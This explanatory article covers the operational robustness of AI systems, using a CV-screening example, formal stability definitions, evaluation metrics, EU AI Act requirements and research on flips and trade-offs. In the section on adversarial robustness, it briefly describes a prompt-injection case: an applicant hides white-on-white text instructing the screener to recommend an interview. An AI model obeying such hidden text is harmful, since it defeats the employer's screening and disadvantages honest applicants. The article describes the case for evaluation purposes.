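# Operational robustness of AI systems: stable performance under small changes in input and environment

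## What the definition says

An AI system has operational robustness when its score on a task stays nearly the same after small changes to its inputs or to the conditions in which it runs. This matters because test conditions differ from those of real use, often in ways that look trivial. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing an eye disease from images. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

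Suppose a company has a system that reads a CV and recommends an interview or a rejection. The company tests it on 500 applications whose correct outcomes it knows, and the system gets 450 right. A technician then reformats the same CVs, turning two columns into one and moving the dates to the left margin, without changing the wording. The system now gets 440 right. It gets 30 applications wrong that it had right before, and 20 right that it had wrong.

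The total has barely moved, which suggests that the system is robust. But 50 applicants got a different recommendation because of a page layout, and some of them would surely say that it is not. Studying the same 500 CVs for longer will not settle this, because the two answers assume different things about what has to stay stable, and how stable.

### In words and in symbols

The definition runs as follows. A system is operationally robust if, for every permitted change to the inputs and every operating context close to the original one, its task score differs from its baseline score by no more than a fixed tolerance. In symbols, for every δ in Δ and every c′ in N(c):

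|S(f; δ(D), c′) − S(f; D, c)| ≤ m

Here f is the screening system and D is the set of 500 applications. The operating context, c, is everything around the input that affects the result, such as the software that extracts text from a PDF or the form in which recruiters enter the job description. S is the task score, which measures how well the system does, here as the share of applications it gets right. The baseline score, S(f; D, c), is the score on unaltered inputs in the original context, which is 450 out of 500, or 0.90.

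The symbol δ stands for a single change to the inputs, here the reformatting, and δ(D) is the same 500 applications after that change. Δ is the set of changes that the claim covers, for example twenty common CV templates, or those twenty plus typing errors. N(c) is the set of contexts that count as close to c, which might include the same set-up with next month's release of the PDF software. The tolerance, m, is the largest difference that still counts as "nearly the same".

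With the context unchanged, the difference in the example is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02. If the company chose m = 0.01, the system fails, and one failure is enough to show that it is not robust. If the company chose m = 0.03, the system passes this test but has not been shown to be robust, because the definition covers every change in Δ and the technician tried only one. Weaker definitions require stability only under most changes, or on average. The definition also covers combinations of changes. A new layout and a new PDF reader might each lower performance by 0.02, which is within a tolerance of 0.03, but together lower it by 0.06.

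Many people who ask about robustness only worry about things getting worse. For them there is a one-sided version, which drops the absolute value and limits the score drop alone:

S(f; D, c) − S(f; δ(D), c′) ≤ m

If the system had got 475 answers right on the reformatted CVs, it would pass the one-sided test at any tolerance but fail the two-sided test at m = 0.03. The one-sided test is the natural choice for a buyer who wants a guaranteed minimum, but it can mislead. A rise from 450 to 475 shows that the system depends on layout, and which layout counts as the "original" may depend only on how the company happened to collect its test set. If the company had started with the other layout, the same system would show a drop of 25 cases. If any of the layouts could equally well have been the baseline, the one-sided test has to hold in both directions, which makes it equivalent to the two-sided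 test.

These formulas set the same tolerance for every change in Δ, whether it is a moved date or a complete redesign. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), which covers robustness with applications in wireless communication, instead limits the deviation in performance to a constant times the size of the perturbation, so a tiny change may reduce performance only slightly. This is stricter near the baseline, but it requires a way to measure how far apart two inputs are, which is fairly straightforward for radio signals but a research problem of its own for CVs.

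### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

Freiesleben and Grote, writing in philosophy of science, give a careful account of what all such definitions have in common. They complain that machine learning researchers either use "robustness" in a narrow technical sense or leave its meaning open, and they note that the word is missing from the indexes of three standard textbooks. They argue that its various uses are related, because robustness is always the relative stability of one thing, the target, under interventions on another, the modifier. The range of interventions that count is the domain, and the amount by which the target may still move is the tolerance.

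People leave most of this out in everyday speech. When they call a coffee machine robust, they mean that it works in a wide range of situations, which they don't list. That is good enough for a coffee machine, but anyone who has to test a system needs to know which situations to test.

The four parts line up with the symbols.

| Part | Symbol | In the screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | S | Share of the 500 applications with the right recommendation |
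| Modifier | D and c | The CVs, and the software and people around the system |
| Domain | Δ and N(c) | The layouts and the nearby set-ups that the claim covers |
| Tolerance | m | Three percentage points, for instance |

Their analysis is broader than the definition of operational robustness, which holds the trained system f fixed and takes the task score as its target. In their analysis, the target can also be a model's individual predictions or the explanations a tool gives for them, and the modifier can be part of the training process, such as the choice of training algorithm. Their definition also doesn't contain the word "small". The domain sets the size of the allowed changes, so whoever specifies Δ and N(c) decides what counts as small. Allowing larger changes makes the requirement harder to meet.

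The definition uses the word "intervention" because Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a causal notion. The target would stay stable if someone manipulated the modifier, whether or not anyone ever does. They argue that causal terms apply to models because models run on physical machines. Even if a model is treated as just a function from inputs to outputs, they say, one can study it by intervening on its inputs, although the causal vocabulary is then heavier than it needs to be. The causal reading affects how the company tests its screening system. Suppose the company skipped the reformatting and compared applicants who happened to send one-column CVs with applicants who happened to send two-column ones. A gap between the groups might come from layout, or from designers and accountants favouring different templates. To isolate the effect of layout, the company has to change the layout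 of the same CVs, which is why D appears on both sides of the formula.

It follows that the sentence "the system is robust" claims nothing until someone has filled in all four parts. The formula makes this easy to check. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with m = 1 every system is robust. Put a change into Δ that blanks out half of each page, set m to 0, and hardly any useful system is. Between these extremes the verdict on the screening system swings with each part:

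- Change the target from the share of right answers to the share of suitable applicants whom the system recommends for interview. Say 100 of the 500 are suitable, the system originally found 90 of them, and all 30 lost cases come from those 90. It now finds 60. The overall score fell by two points and this one fell by thirty.
- Change the modifier from the CVs to the PDF software, and the reformatting test has no bearing on the claim at all.
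- Widen the domain from one template to twenty, and the company has one result where it needs twenty.
- Move the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.01, and a pass becomes a fail on identical data.

Which of these choices is correct depends on the application. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Most people would agree, but that is a judgement about stakes, which no formula supplies. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) reach the same point from a regulatory perspective in *Lost in Vagueness*. They ask whether a definition much like the verbal one above covers all perturbations or only some, which performance has to hold, and how steadily. They propose separating robustness "of what" from robustness "to what".

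ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of documents on the robustness of neural networks, describes robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". Read literally, this definition covers every possible condition and does not specify how much performance may drop. Freiesleben and Grote point out that requiring robustness under all conditions makes little sense, because the no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics imply that every model performs worse under some conditions. No model can therefore meet the definition if it is read literally, so readers have to supply the missing limits themselves.

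### Generalisation, attacks and repeated runs

Generalisation, in its basic sense, is success on new cases of the same kind as the old ones. To test it, the company would collect 500 new applications from the same source and check whether the system again gets about 90% right. If those applications all use the old template, the system could pass the test and still make more errors on a new template.

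Researchers disagree somewhat about how the two properties relate. In *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020) postulate that robustness is independent of accuracy. On this view, a classifier that always gives the same answer is maximally robust. Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation a necessary condition for robustness, and say that a model that performs badly under ordinary conditions has more serious problems than a lack of robustness.

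The formula supports Tibo and colleagues' view. A screening system that rejects everybody would be right about the 400 unsuitable applicants, score 0.80 in every layout, and satisfy the definition with m = 0. Freiesleben and Grote's own definition doesn't rule this system out either, so their condition works better as advice on when robustness is worth investigating. A second requirement is needed to prevent a useless system from being certified as robust. *Robust Processing and Learning* adds a limit on the level of performance itself, which for the screening system would mean a minimum score under every permitted change.

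*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) distinguishes operational robustness, which concerns natural variation in conditions, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to make the model fail. An applicant who hides white text on a white background, telling the system to recommend an interview, belongs to the second category. The same inequality applies in both cases, but the motive affects which δ occurs. Ordinary applicants choose layouts for their own reasons, while an attacker searches Δ for the most damaging change. Good results on common templates are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform under attack.

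Paul and colleagues also distinguish two ways of measuring robustness. A "macro" approach compares performance across whole scenarios, such as a self-driving car's object detection in sun and in fog. A "micro" approach alters individual inputs and checks for failure. They apply the micro approach to programs that write code from a description. For each task, they look for the smallest rewording that makes the model fail, then average that distance over the tasks, instead of fixing the permitted changes and measuring the loss. The definition with S and Δ mixes the two approaches, since it alters individual inputs but uses the score over the whole set.

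Repeatability is how consistent a system's results are when nothing changes between runs. Many current systems, including language models, can give different answers to the same input, so three runs on the original 500 CVs might yield scores of 450, 446 and 453. A perfectly repeatable system can still lack robustness if it gets the same poor result on the new layout every time. Poor repeatability makes robustness harder to test. If the score varies by several cases between identical runs, S has to be an average over runs, and part of the gap between 450 and 440 may be noise. It then takes a statistical test to judge whether a difference of ten cases out of 500 exceeds that noise.

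### A legal requirement without a definition

This has practical consequences for the screening company. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices and places its strictest requirements on high-risk AI systems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that these include AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, as well as systems that pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The provider must meet these requirements. This is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

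The list of areas in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications". In the European Commission's examples on its *Employment* page, a tool that scores and ranks candidates for recruiters is high-risk, but one that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is not, because it has no material influence on who gets the job. A system that recommends interviews and rejections is clearly high-risk, and the company that sells it is a provider.

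Article 15 obliges that company to achieve an "appropriate level" of robustness, in the words of the European Commission's *Article 15* page, but does not define robustness. The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists 68 numbered definitions, including one for "performance of an AI system" (its ability to achieve its intended purpose), but none for robustness. Nolte and colleagues note that the term "robustness" is new to EU legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrites the definition of a safety component and adds two terms for company sizes, but leaves robustness undefined. Lawmakers had no agreed definition to adopt, since *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) found no consensus among policymakers on what robustness means, how to measure it or what threshold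 a system has to reach.

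## Stable scores and stable answers

The company has no legal definition to follow, so it has to decide for itself what should stay stable. In the screening example, this could be the score, which moved by two points, or the set of 500 recommendations, of which 50 changed.

Score stability is the property in the formula above, with m as its tolerance. Output stability concerns the individual answers. Write f(x, c) for the answer the system gives to case x in context c, and n for the number of cases. A system has output stability with tolerance q if, for every δ in Δ and every c′ in N(c):

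(number of cases x in D with f(δ(x), c′) ≠ f(x, c)) / n ≤ q

With q = 0, every answer has to stay the same. The reformatting changes 50 of the 500 answers, a fraction of 0.10, so with a tolerance of 0.03 for both properties, the screening system passes the score test but fails the output test.

Gains offset losses in the score, but both count as flips. If L cases go from right to wrong and G cases go from wrong to right, the score drops by (L − G)/n, while the share of flips is (L + G)/n. If the system had lost 50 correct cases and gained 50, the total would have stayed at 450, but 100 applicants would have received a different recommendation. Score stability therefore does not imply output stability, even with m = 0.

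Stable output does not imply a stable score either, because the right answer can change. Suppose the recruiter adds a required certificate to the job description, and 25 applicants whom the system had rightly recommended don't have it. The company would want the system to change its answers for those applicants. If the system overlooks the new requirement and returns the same 500 recommendations, its score falls from 450 to 425.

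When a change preserves the right answers, stable output does protect the score. Tibo and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call "trivial but noteworthy". If a system has accuracy α, a perturbation alters the right answer in a share ε of cases, and the system's answer changes in a share δ of cases, then its accuracy afterwards is at least α − ε − δ. For the reformatting, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.90 − 0 − 0.10 = 0.80. The system scored higher, at 0.88, because of the 20 gains. For the new certificate, the guaranteed minimum is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0 = 0.85, which was the system's actual accuracy.

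On a yes-or-no task, every changed answer is a flip, but when a task has several right answers, the answer can change without a flip. If five applicants are suitable and the system has to choose one to interview, it might choose Anna on the old layout and Ben on the new one. Both answers are right, so the score stays the same, even though Anna lost the interview because the layout changed.

### What the total leaves out

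The system that rejects every applicant never changes an answer, so it passes both the output test and the score test. Reporting its baseline score would not reveal the problem, because 0.80 looks fairly good. The company would have to compare that score with the score from giving every applicant the same answer, or show that the system finds none of the suitable applicants.

A system that scores zero everywhere has perfect score stability, because its score cannot fall, but its answers may still change. For example, a tool that always misreads an applicant's years of experience from the CV may return a different wrong number for every layout. Milder versions occur in practice. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text in front of test questions and measured how language models' answers changed. GPT-4.1 looked stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set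 of very hard questions, but it had answered only 3.8% of them correctly to begin with. The researchers point out that a model with such a low score has little room to change.

Losses can also be concentrated in one group. Say 60 of the 500 applicants have foreign degrees, and the system was right about 54 of them, the same 90% as for everyone else. If all 30 losses from the reformatting fall in this group and all 20 gains fall outside it, the system is now right about only 24 of the 60, or 40%. For the other 440 applicants, its accuracy rises from 90% to almost 95%. The system is still right about 440 of all 500 applicants, and 50 answers still flip, so neither figure shows the drop for applicants with foreign degrees.

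Besides the total, a robustness claim needs the baseline score, the flips in each direction, and separate scores for the groups that matter. Direction matters because researchers count flips differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which changed names and number formats in maths problems, counts only cases that go from right to wrong. By that count, the screening system's flip rate would be 6% instead of 10%. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the AI Act's documentation rules already call for accuracy levels from providers for relevant persons or groups.

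### Points, percentages and capped ratios

Researchers express a score change in at least three ways. The absolute difference in the example is 2 points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the baseline score, 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. The capped ratio is the new score divided by the baseline score, with any value above 1 set to 1. In the example it is 0.978. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the capped ratio for agents.

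| Score before and after | Change in points | Relative drop | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.88 | −2 | 2.2% | 0.978 |
| 0.10 → 0.08 | −2 | 20% | 0.800 |
| 0.90 → 0.95 | +5 | −5.6% | 1 |
| 0 → 0.02 | +2 | undefined | undefined |

The measures differ most when the baseline is low. A system that falls from 50 right answers to 40 loses ten cases, as the screening system did, but those ten are a fifth of its right answers. An employer who has to deal with each wrong decision will care about the number of cases lost. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detection in noisy images, favors the uncapped ratio for comparing models because it is "independent of absolute performance". Dividing by the baseline puts strong and weak models on one scale, but in the same study, more accurate models tended to have higher ratios, so the ratio is not independent of accuracy in practice.

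In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) object to using the relative drop for everyday variation, because such variation can raise scores as well as lower them. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while the reverse is a "drop" of −700%, so rises dominate any average. Undefined cases are an even bigger problem when researchers calculate the drop case by case, because every wrong answer has a baseline of zero. Some studies leave these cases out. In the screening example, that would remove the 20 gains, and the average drop over the remaining 480 cases would be 30/480, or 6.25%, nearly three times the figure from the totals.

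Their alternative is Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. With p as the old score and p′ as the new one:

h = 2 arcsin √p′ − 2 arcsin √p

Dividing h by π gives a value between −1 and 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 becomes −0.5, and the reverse becomes +0.5. The value is still defined when the baseline is zero. The value for the reformatting is −0.02.

Capping the ratios at 1 prevents a gain on one layout from making up for a loss on another when the ratios are averaged. But it also makes a rise in score look like perfect stability. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 57.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and gained 8.5 points when Zhang and colleagues put meaningless words in front of the questions. Its capped ratio would be 1, although this result was the least stable in the study by their measure.

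The choice of accuracy metric can also make a system look better than it is. In the earlier case, all 30 losses fall on the 100 suitable applicants, and the 20 gains are unsuitable people whom the system now rejects.

| Metric | Old layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all 500 recommendations that are right | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Precision: share of recommended applicants who are suitable | 0.69 | 0.75 |
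| Recall: share of suitable applicants whom the system recommends | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of the shares right among suitable and unsuitable applicants | 0.90 | 0.775 |

With a tolerance of 0.03, the system passes on accuracy and fails badly on balanced accuracy. A company that reported only precision could truthfully say that the new layout had improved its product. The AI Act doesn't prescribe a metric. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, providers have to list the metrics they used and justify them for the specific system. That justification is worth more if the company writes it before seeing the results.

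### Equal scores, different answers

Much of the early evidence on flips came from compressed language models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, for example by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and developers usually defended it by showing that accuracy had barely fallen. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared six compression schemes with the original models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 points, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They believed they were the first to identify this effect, although *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that Xu and colleagues had defined a flip rate for compressed models in 2021. Compression changes f itself, so this is not strictly a test of operational robustness, but the arithmetic relating flips to accuracy is the same.

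Gains and losses nearly cancel, which is surprising because on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more easily. One compression scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

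The screening example has the same pattern. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives a formula that links accuracy before a change, A, accuracy after it, Ã, and the share of answers that stay the same, A\*:

|Ã − A| = |(1 − 2A)(1 − A\*)|

For two possible answers, the formula holds if right and wrong answers are equally likely to change. With A and A\* both at 0.90, the score should fall by 8 percentage points, to 410 right answers. It fell only to 440, because the system changed 40% of its wrong answers and under 7% of its right ones. The formula also implies that when a system is right less than half the time, making its answers more stable lowers its accuracy under perturbation, because a changed answer is more likely to become right than wrong.

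Changes to the input also produce gains and losses that cancel out in the score. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions, reports that swapping easily confused words left every model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found in six models that right-to-wrong flips on altered French questions were concentrated where the original margin was small. A small margin is therefore a useful warning sign, but a model's confidence can mislead once the input has changed. When Qwen3-14B was between 40% and 50% confident, it was right 51% of the time on the original questions and 34% on heavily altered ones, although its average confidence was about 46% on both.

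The best evidence on recent models comes from Zhang and colleagues, who put about 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, using ten different texts. They ran each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it to estimate the model's probability of answering correctly in each condition. They defined instability as the average absolute change in this probability. They also measured the average drop in this probability for the worst-affected tenth of the questions, and they subtracted from both figures what repeated runs alone would produce.

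On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1's accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place, but its instability was 4.3 points, and it lost 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its overall score changed by at most 0.9 points, and it lost at most 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points overall on GPQA and 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. A change of ten thousand tokens is not small, but ten tokens were enough to cause some instability.

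The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero on MMLU-Pro, so knowing which questions are fragile for one model helps little with another. Letting the models reason before answering helped. For example, GPT-4.1's loss on the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points when it worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step.

### Posterior Agreement

Some researchers would measure robustness without using accuracy at all. In *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) object that most evaluations treat robustness as a kind of generalisation and measure it by a score on altered data. They say this approach has no theoretical justification. The flips above show one of its practical weaknesses. Another is that accuracy detects a disturbance only when it turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

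Their measure, Posterior Agreement, compares the probabilities behind the answers. For each pair of an original input x and an altered input δ(x), it multiplies the two probabilities that the system gives to each possible answer j, and adds up the products:

Σⱼ p(j | x) · p(j | δ(x))

If the screening system is 95% sure of an interview on both layouts, the agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. If it is only 60% sure on the new layout, the agreement falls to 0.59, although the recommendation is the same. If it is only 10% sure, the recommendation flips and the agreement is 0.14. The full measure averages the logarithms of these agreement values over all pairs, after rescaling the system's confidence by whatever factor makes the agreement highest. The rescaling prevents low confidence alone from making a system look unstable.

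Carvalho and colleagues tested the measure on adversarial attacks and on data from unfamiliar domains, varying the size of the shift and the share of inputs it affected. The measure distinguished between models more clearly than accuracy-based measures did, and it could be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The screening company could therefore use it on this month's applications, before anyone knows which applicants were suitable.

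Posterior Agreement doesn't need correct answers, which is also its main limitation. A system that rejects everybody with complete confidence gets a perfect score, and so does one that ignores the new certificate. The company would also need the system's probabilities, which it may not have if it builds on another firm's language model. Posterior Agreement is best seen as a finer version of output stability, and both need a baseline score alongside them.

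### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Developers may have to trade stability for accuracy, or accuracy for stability. The debate over this trade-off grew out of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. Such models resist attacks better but often do worse on ordinary inputs. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two aims inherently conflict for some kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the trade-off to features that predict the answer well but that a tiny change can destroy.

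Layout could be such a feature. If the vacancy is in accounting and accountants favour one template, the template is a real clue. A system that uses it might get 450 applications right. One that ignores layout might get only 442 right, but reformatting an application cannot change its answer.

Recent theoretical results differ on how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. It proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training leaves a fixed amount of extra error on ordinary inputs, even with unlimited data. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that the loss of accuracy can be small. For classifiers of any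 complexity that must withstand changes of size up to ε, they show that the boundary between the two classes moves from its ideal position by a distance at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the ideal boundary is regular enough. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value therefore reduces the first bound to a half and the second to a quarter.

These theorems don't contradict each other. Morris and colleagues say that earlier proofs found incompatibility because they covered only simple classifiers, and their own bound concerns the position of a decision boundary rather than accuracy. Tibo and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that the two camps disagreed less about facts than about what "robustness" should mean.

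In practice, robust image models are still less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared published robust models with models trained only for accuracy, which the standard leaderboard for robust models does not do. It found that the gap has narrowed but remains substantial, especially on harder datasets. Part of the gap comes from requiring models to resist every permitted change. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that requiring resistance to most changes instead eases the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, both in theory and in experiments.

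For everyday variation, by contrast, accuracy and stability mostly rise together. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provided early evidence, finding that image models with higher original accuracy lost less accuracy on newly collected test images, though this tested generalisation rather than stability. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models questions from six datasets in 24 versions each, with changes such as paraphrases and added random characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure.

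Some of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic, because a model that is always right always gives the same answer. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated how often a model's answers would agree if its answer to each version of a question were right or wrong independently. On IMDB film reviews, where the models were right 95% to 97% of the time, independent answers would have agreed on 33% to 54% of questions, but the models' answers agreed on 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss differed by only one point in accuracy but by 22 points in consistency.

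Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to pay less attention to measuring robustness, since it will improve along with performance. Results from Zhang and colleagues give reason to doubt this. On MMLU, Google's Gemma 4 12B went from 58.5% accuracy in its base version to 78.5% in its instruction-tuned version, while the loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions grew from 24.5 to 40.7 points. The two findings can both be true, because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues mainly compare easy tasks with hard ones, while the Gemma figures follow one model on one task. The screening company also follows one system on one task when it updates its system, so a better score after an update is no evidence that the recommendations have become more stable.

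## Small changes to the input

The screening company also has to decide which changes to the CVs belong in Δ. For numbers and images, it can define "small" exactly by choosing a distance measure and a limit. Researchers have not agreed on a distance measure for text, and changing a few letters can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### Numbers and images

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose a tiny image has the pixels (100, 120, 130, 200) and an altered copy has (103, 116, 130, 200). The pixels differ by 3, 4, 0 and 0. Researchers mostly use two distances:

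L∞ = largest single difference = 4

L2 = √(3² + 4² + 0² + 0²) = 5

The tester chooses one of the two distances, L∞ or L2, and sets a limit, ε. Δ then contains every change whose distance is at most ε. The choice matters because the two distances can rank changes in opposite orders. In an image with a million pixels, brightening every pixel by 4 gives an L∞ distance of 4 and an L2 distance of 4 × √1,000,000 = 4,000. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 255 under both. A limit on L∞ therefore allows faint changes across the whole image, while a limit on L2 allows strong changes to a few pixels.

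Neither distance matches what people see. In a picture of black and white stripes one pixel wide, moving the stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by 255. That is the largest possible change under either distance, but most people would not notice it.

Changes to numbers in different units need scaling before they can be compared, since a difference of 1 is small for a salary but large for years of experience. One solution is to limit each change to a percentage of the original value.

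Testers usually grade the severity of blur, fog or camera noise by the settings of the process that produces it, such as the width of the blur or the spread of the random numbers added to each pixel. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, has 15 such corruptions at five severity levels each. A tester can use these levels to find where the score drop exceeds m, but can't use them to compare corruptions, because level 3 blur and level 3 noise aren't measured in the same unit.

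### Text

The edit distance between two texts is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. It suits typing errors, since "manger" is one edit away from "manager". It works badly for synonyms, since changing "managed a team" to "led a team" takes five edits, while changing it to "damaged a team" takes only two. Moving the education section of a CV above the work history can take hundreds of edits, although the words stay the same.

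Another method uses a language model to turn the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes to test questions. The average similarity between original and altered questions was 0.962, where 1 means the same direction, but some of these changes still lowered strong models' accuracy by several points.

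Other measures are no better at predicting which rewordings cause failures. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. The correlation between closeness in meaning and stability of the grades was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) generated paraphrases of factual questions and found that those that caused wrong answers were similar to the harmless ones in word count and sentence structure. A distance can define Δ without predicting failures, but if it reflects neither how much a rewording changes the meaning nor how much it affects the system, the tester has no good reason to choose one limit over another.

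Researchers choose which kinds of change to test and how large to make each one, and the changes are not always small. By default, Romanou and colleagues gave each word a 50% chance of a typing error, a higher error rate than in most applicants' CVs.

### When the answer should change

Suppose an applicant writes "I do not have a work permit". Deleting "not" and a space takes only four single-character edits, but it should change the recommendation if the job requires a permit. Another applicant replaces "I managed a team of twelve for six years" with "For six years, a dozen people reported to me". This changes most of the sentence, but the recommendation should stay the same.

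A system is too stable if its output stays the same when removing a "not" from the input changes the correct answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that image models can ignore relevant changes as well as react to irrelevant ones, which is the better-known fault. They could alter the content that determines the class of almost any image without changing the model's internal activations. They traced the problem partly to the standard training objective, which does not do enough to prevent it.

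Making a model resist small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that alter the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took image models with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size would alter their answers. They found changes below that size that altered the right answer, according to human labellers, so the models were guaranteed to keep answers that had become wrong.

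The conflict follows from the definitions. Let y(x) be the right answer to case x, and suppose that Δ contains a change δ that alters the right answer, so y(δ(x)) ≠ y(x). Suppose also that the system answers the original case correctly, so f(x) = y(x).

- If the system keeps its answer, then f(δ(x)) = y(x) ≠ y(δ(x)), and it is wrong about the altered case.
- If the system is right about the altered case, then f(δ(x)) = y(δ(x)) ≠ f(x), and it has changed its answer.

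A system can therefore be right every time and have perfect output stability only if y(δ(x)) = y(x) for every case and every permitted change. The changes in Δ must therefore preserve meaning, which limits the size of ε for numerical inputs. If a job requires five years of experience, applicants with 4.9 and 5.1 years should get different recommendations, so a test that allows changes of 0.2 years has to leave out cases near the five-year threshold.

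Tests of score stability can include changes of meaning if the tester works out a new right answer for each altered case, as in the example of the added certificate. If the tester marks altered cases against the old answers, the changes must preserve meaning, because otherwise the test rewards systems that overlook them.

It therefore makes sense to test both kinds of change. Contrast sets, which Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, contain test questions with small edits that usually change the right answer, so a model has to notice the edit to score well. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, reworded 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science five times each. They also replaced the numbers in most of the problems and recalculated the answers. Models had to solve the problems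 by writing and running code. GPT-5.5 with reasoning was right 97.6% of the time on the original problems, and no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy on either kind of variant.

Ran and colleagues also built "trap" problems by changing one condition so that the usual method no longer worked. Models that had solved the original problem still failed its trap version 3% of the time in the best of nine configurations and 36% of the time in the worst. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong value that the researchers had predicted from the usual method. Testing only with paraphrases would not have revealed these failures.

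### Checking that the meaning survived

A tester can use rules, people or another model to check that a change preserves the input's meaning. Rules take little effort to apply and work best when they prevent damaging changes from being made. Romanou and colleagues, for example, didn't allow typing errors in equations. They counted a change as preserving meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the question kept the information needed to find it.

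To check whether the changes damaged the questions, three experts labelled 35 questions for each combination of six question sets and the four riskiest changes, and GPT-5 judged 100 per combination. GPT-5 found five damaged questions out of 2,400. Typical problems were splitting the phrase "greater than" and deleting a small word such as "of" from a statement about quantities.

That suggests an error rate of 0.2%, but the true rate may be higher. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 94% of cases. Since it flagged almost no questions, most of the other 6% were presumably questions that the experts considered damaged but GPT-5 did not flag. Damaged questions could explain a good part of the score drops when those drops are only a few points.

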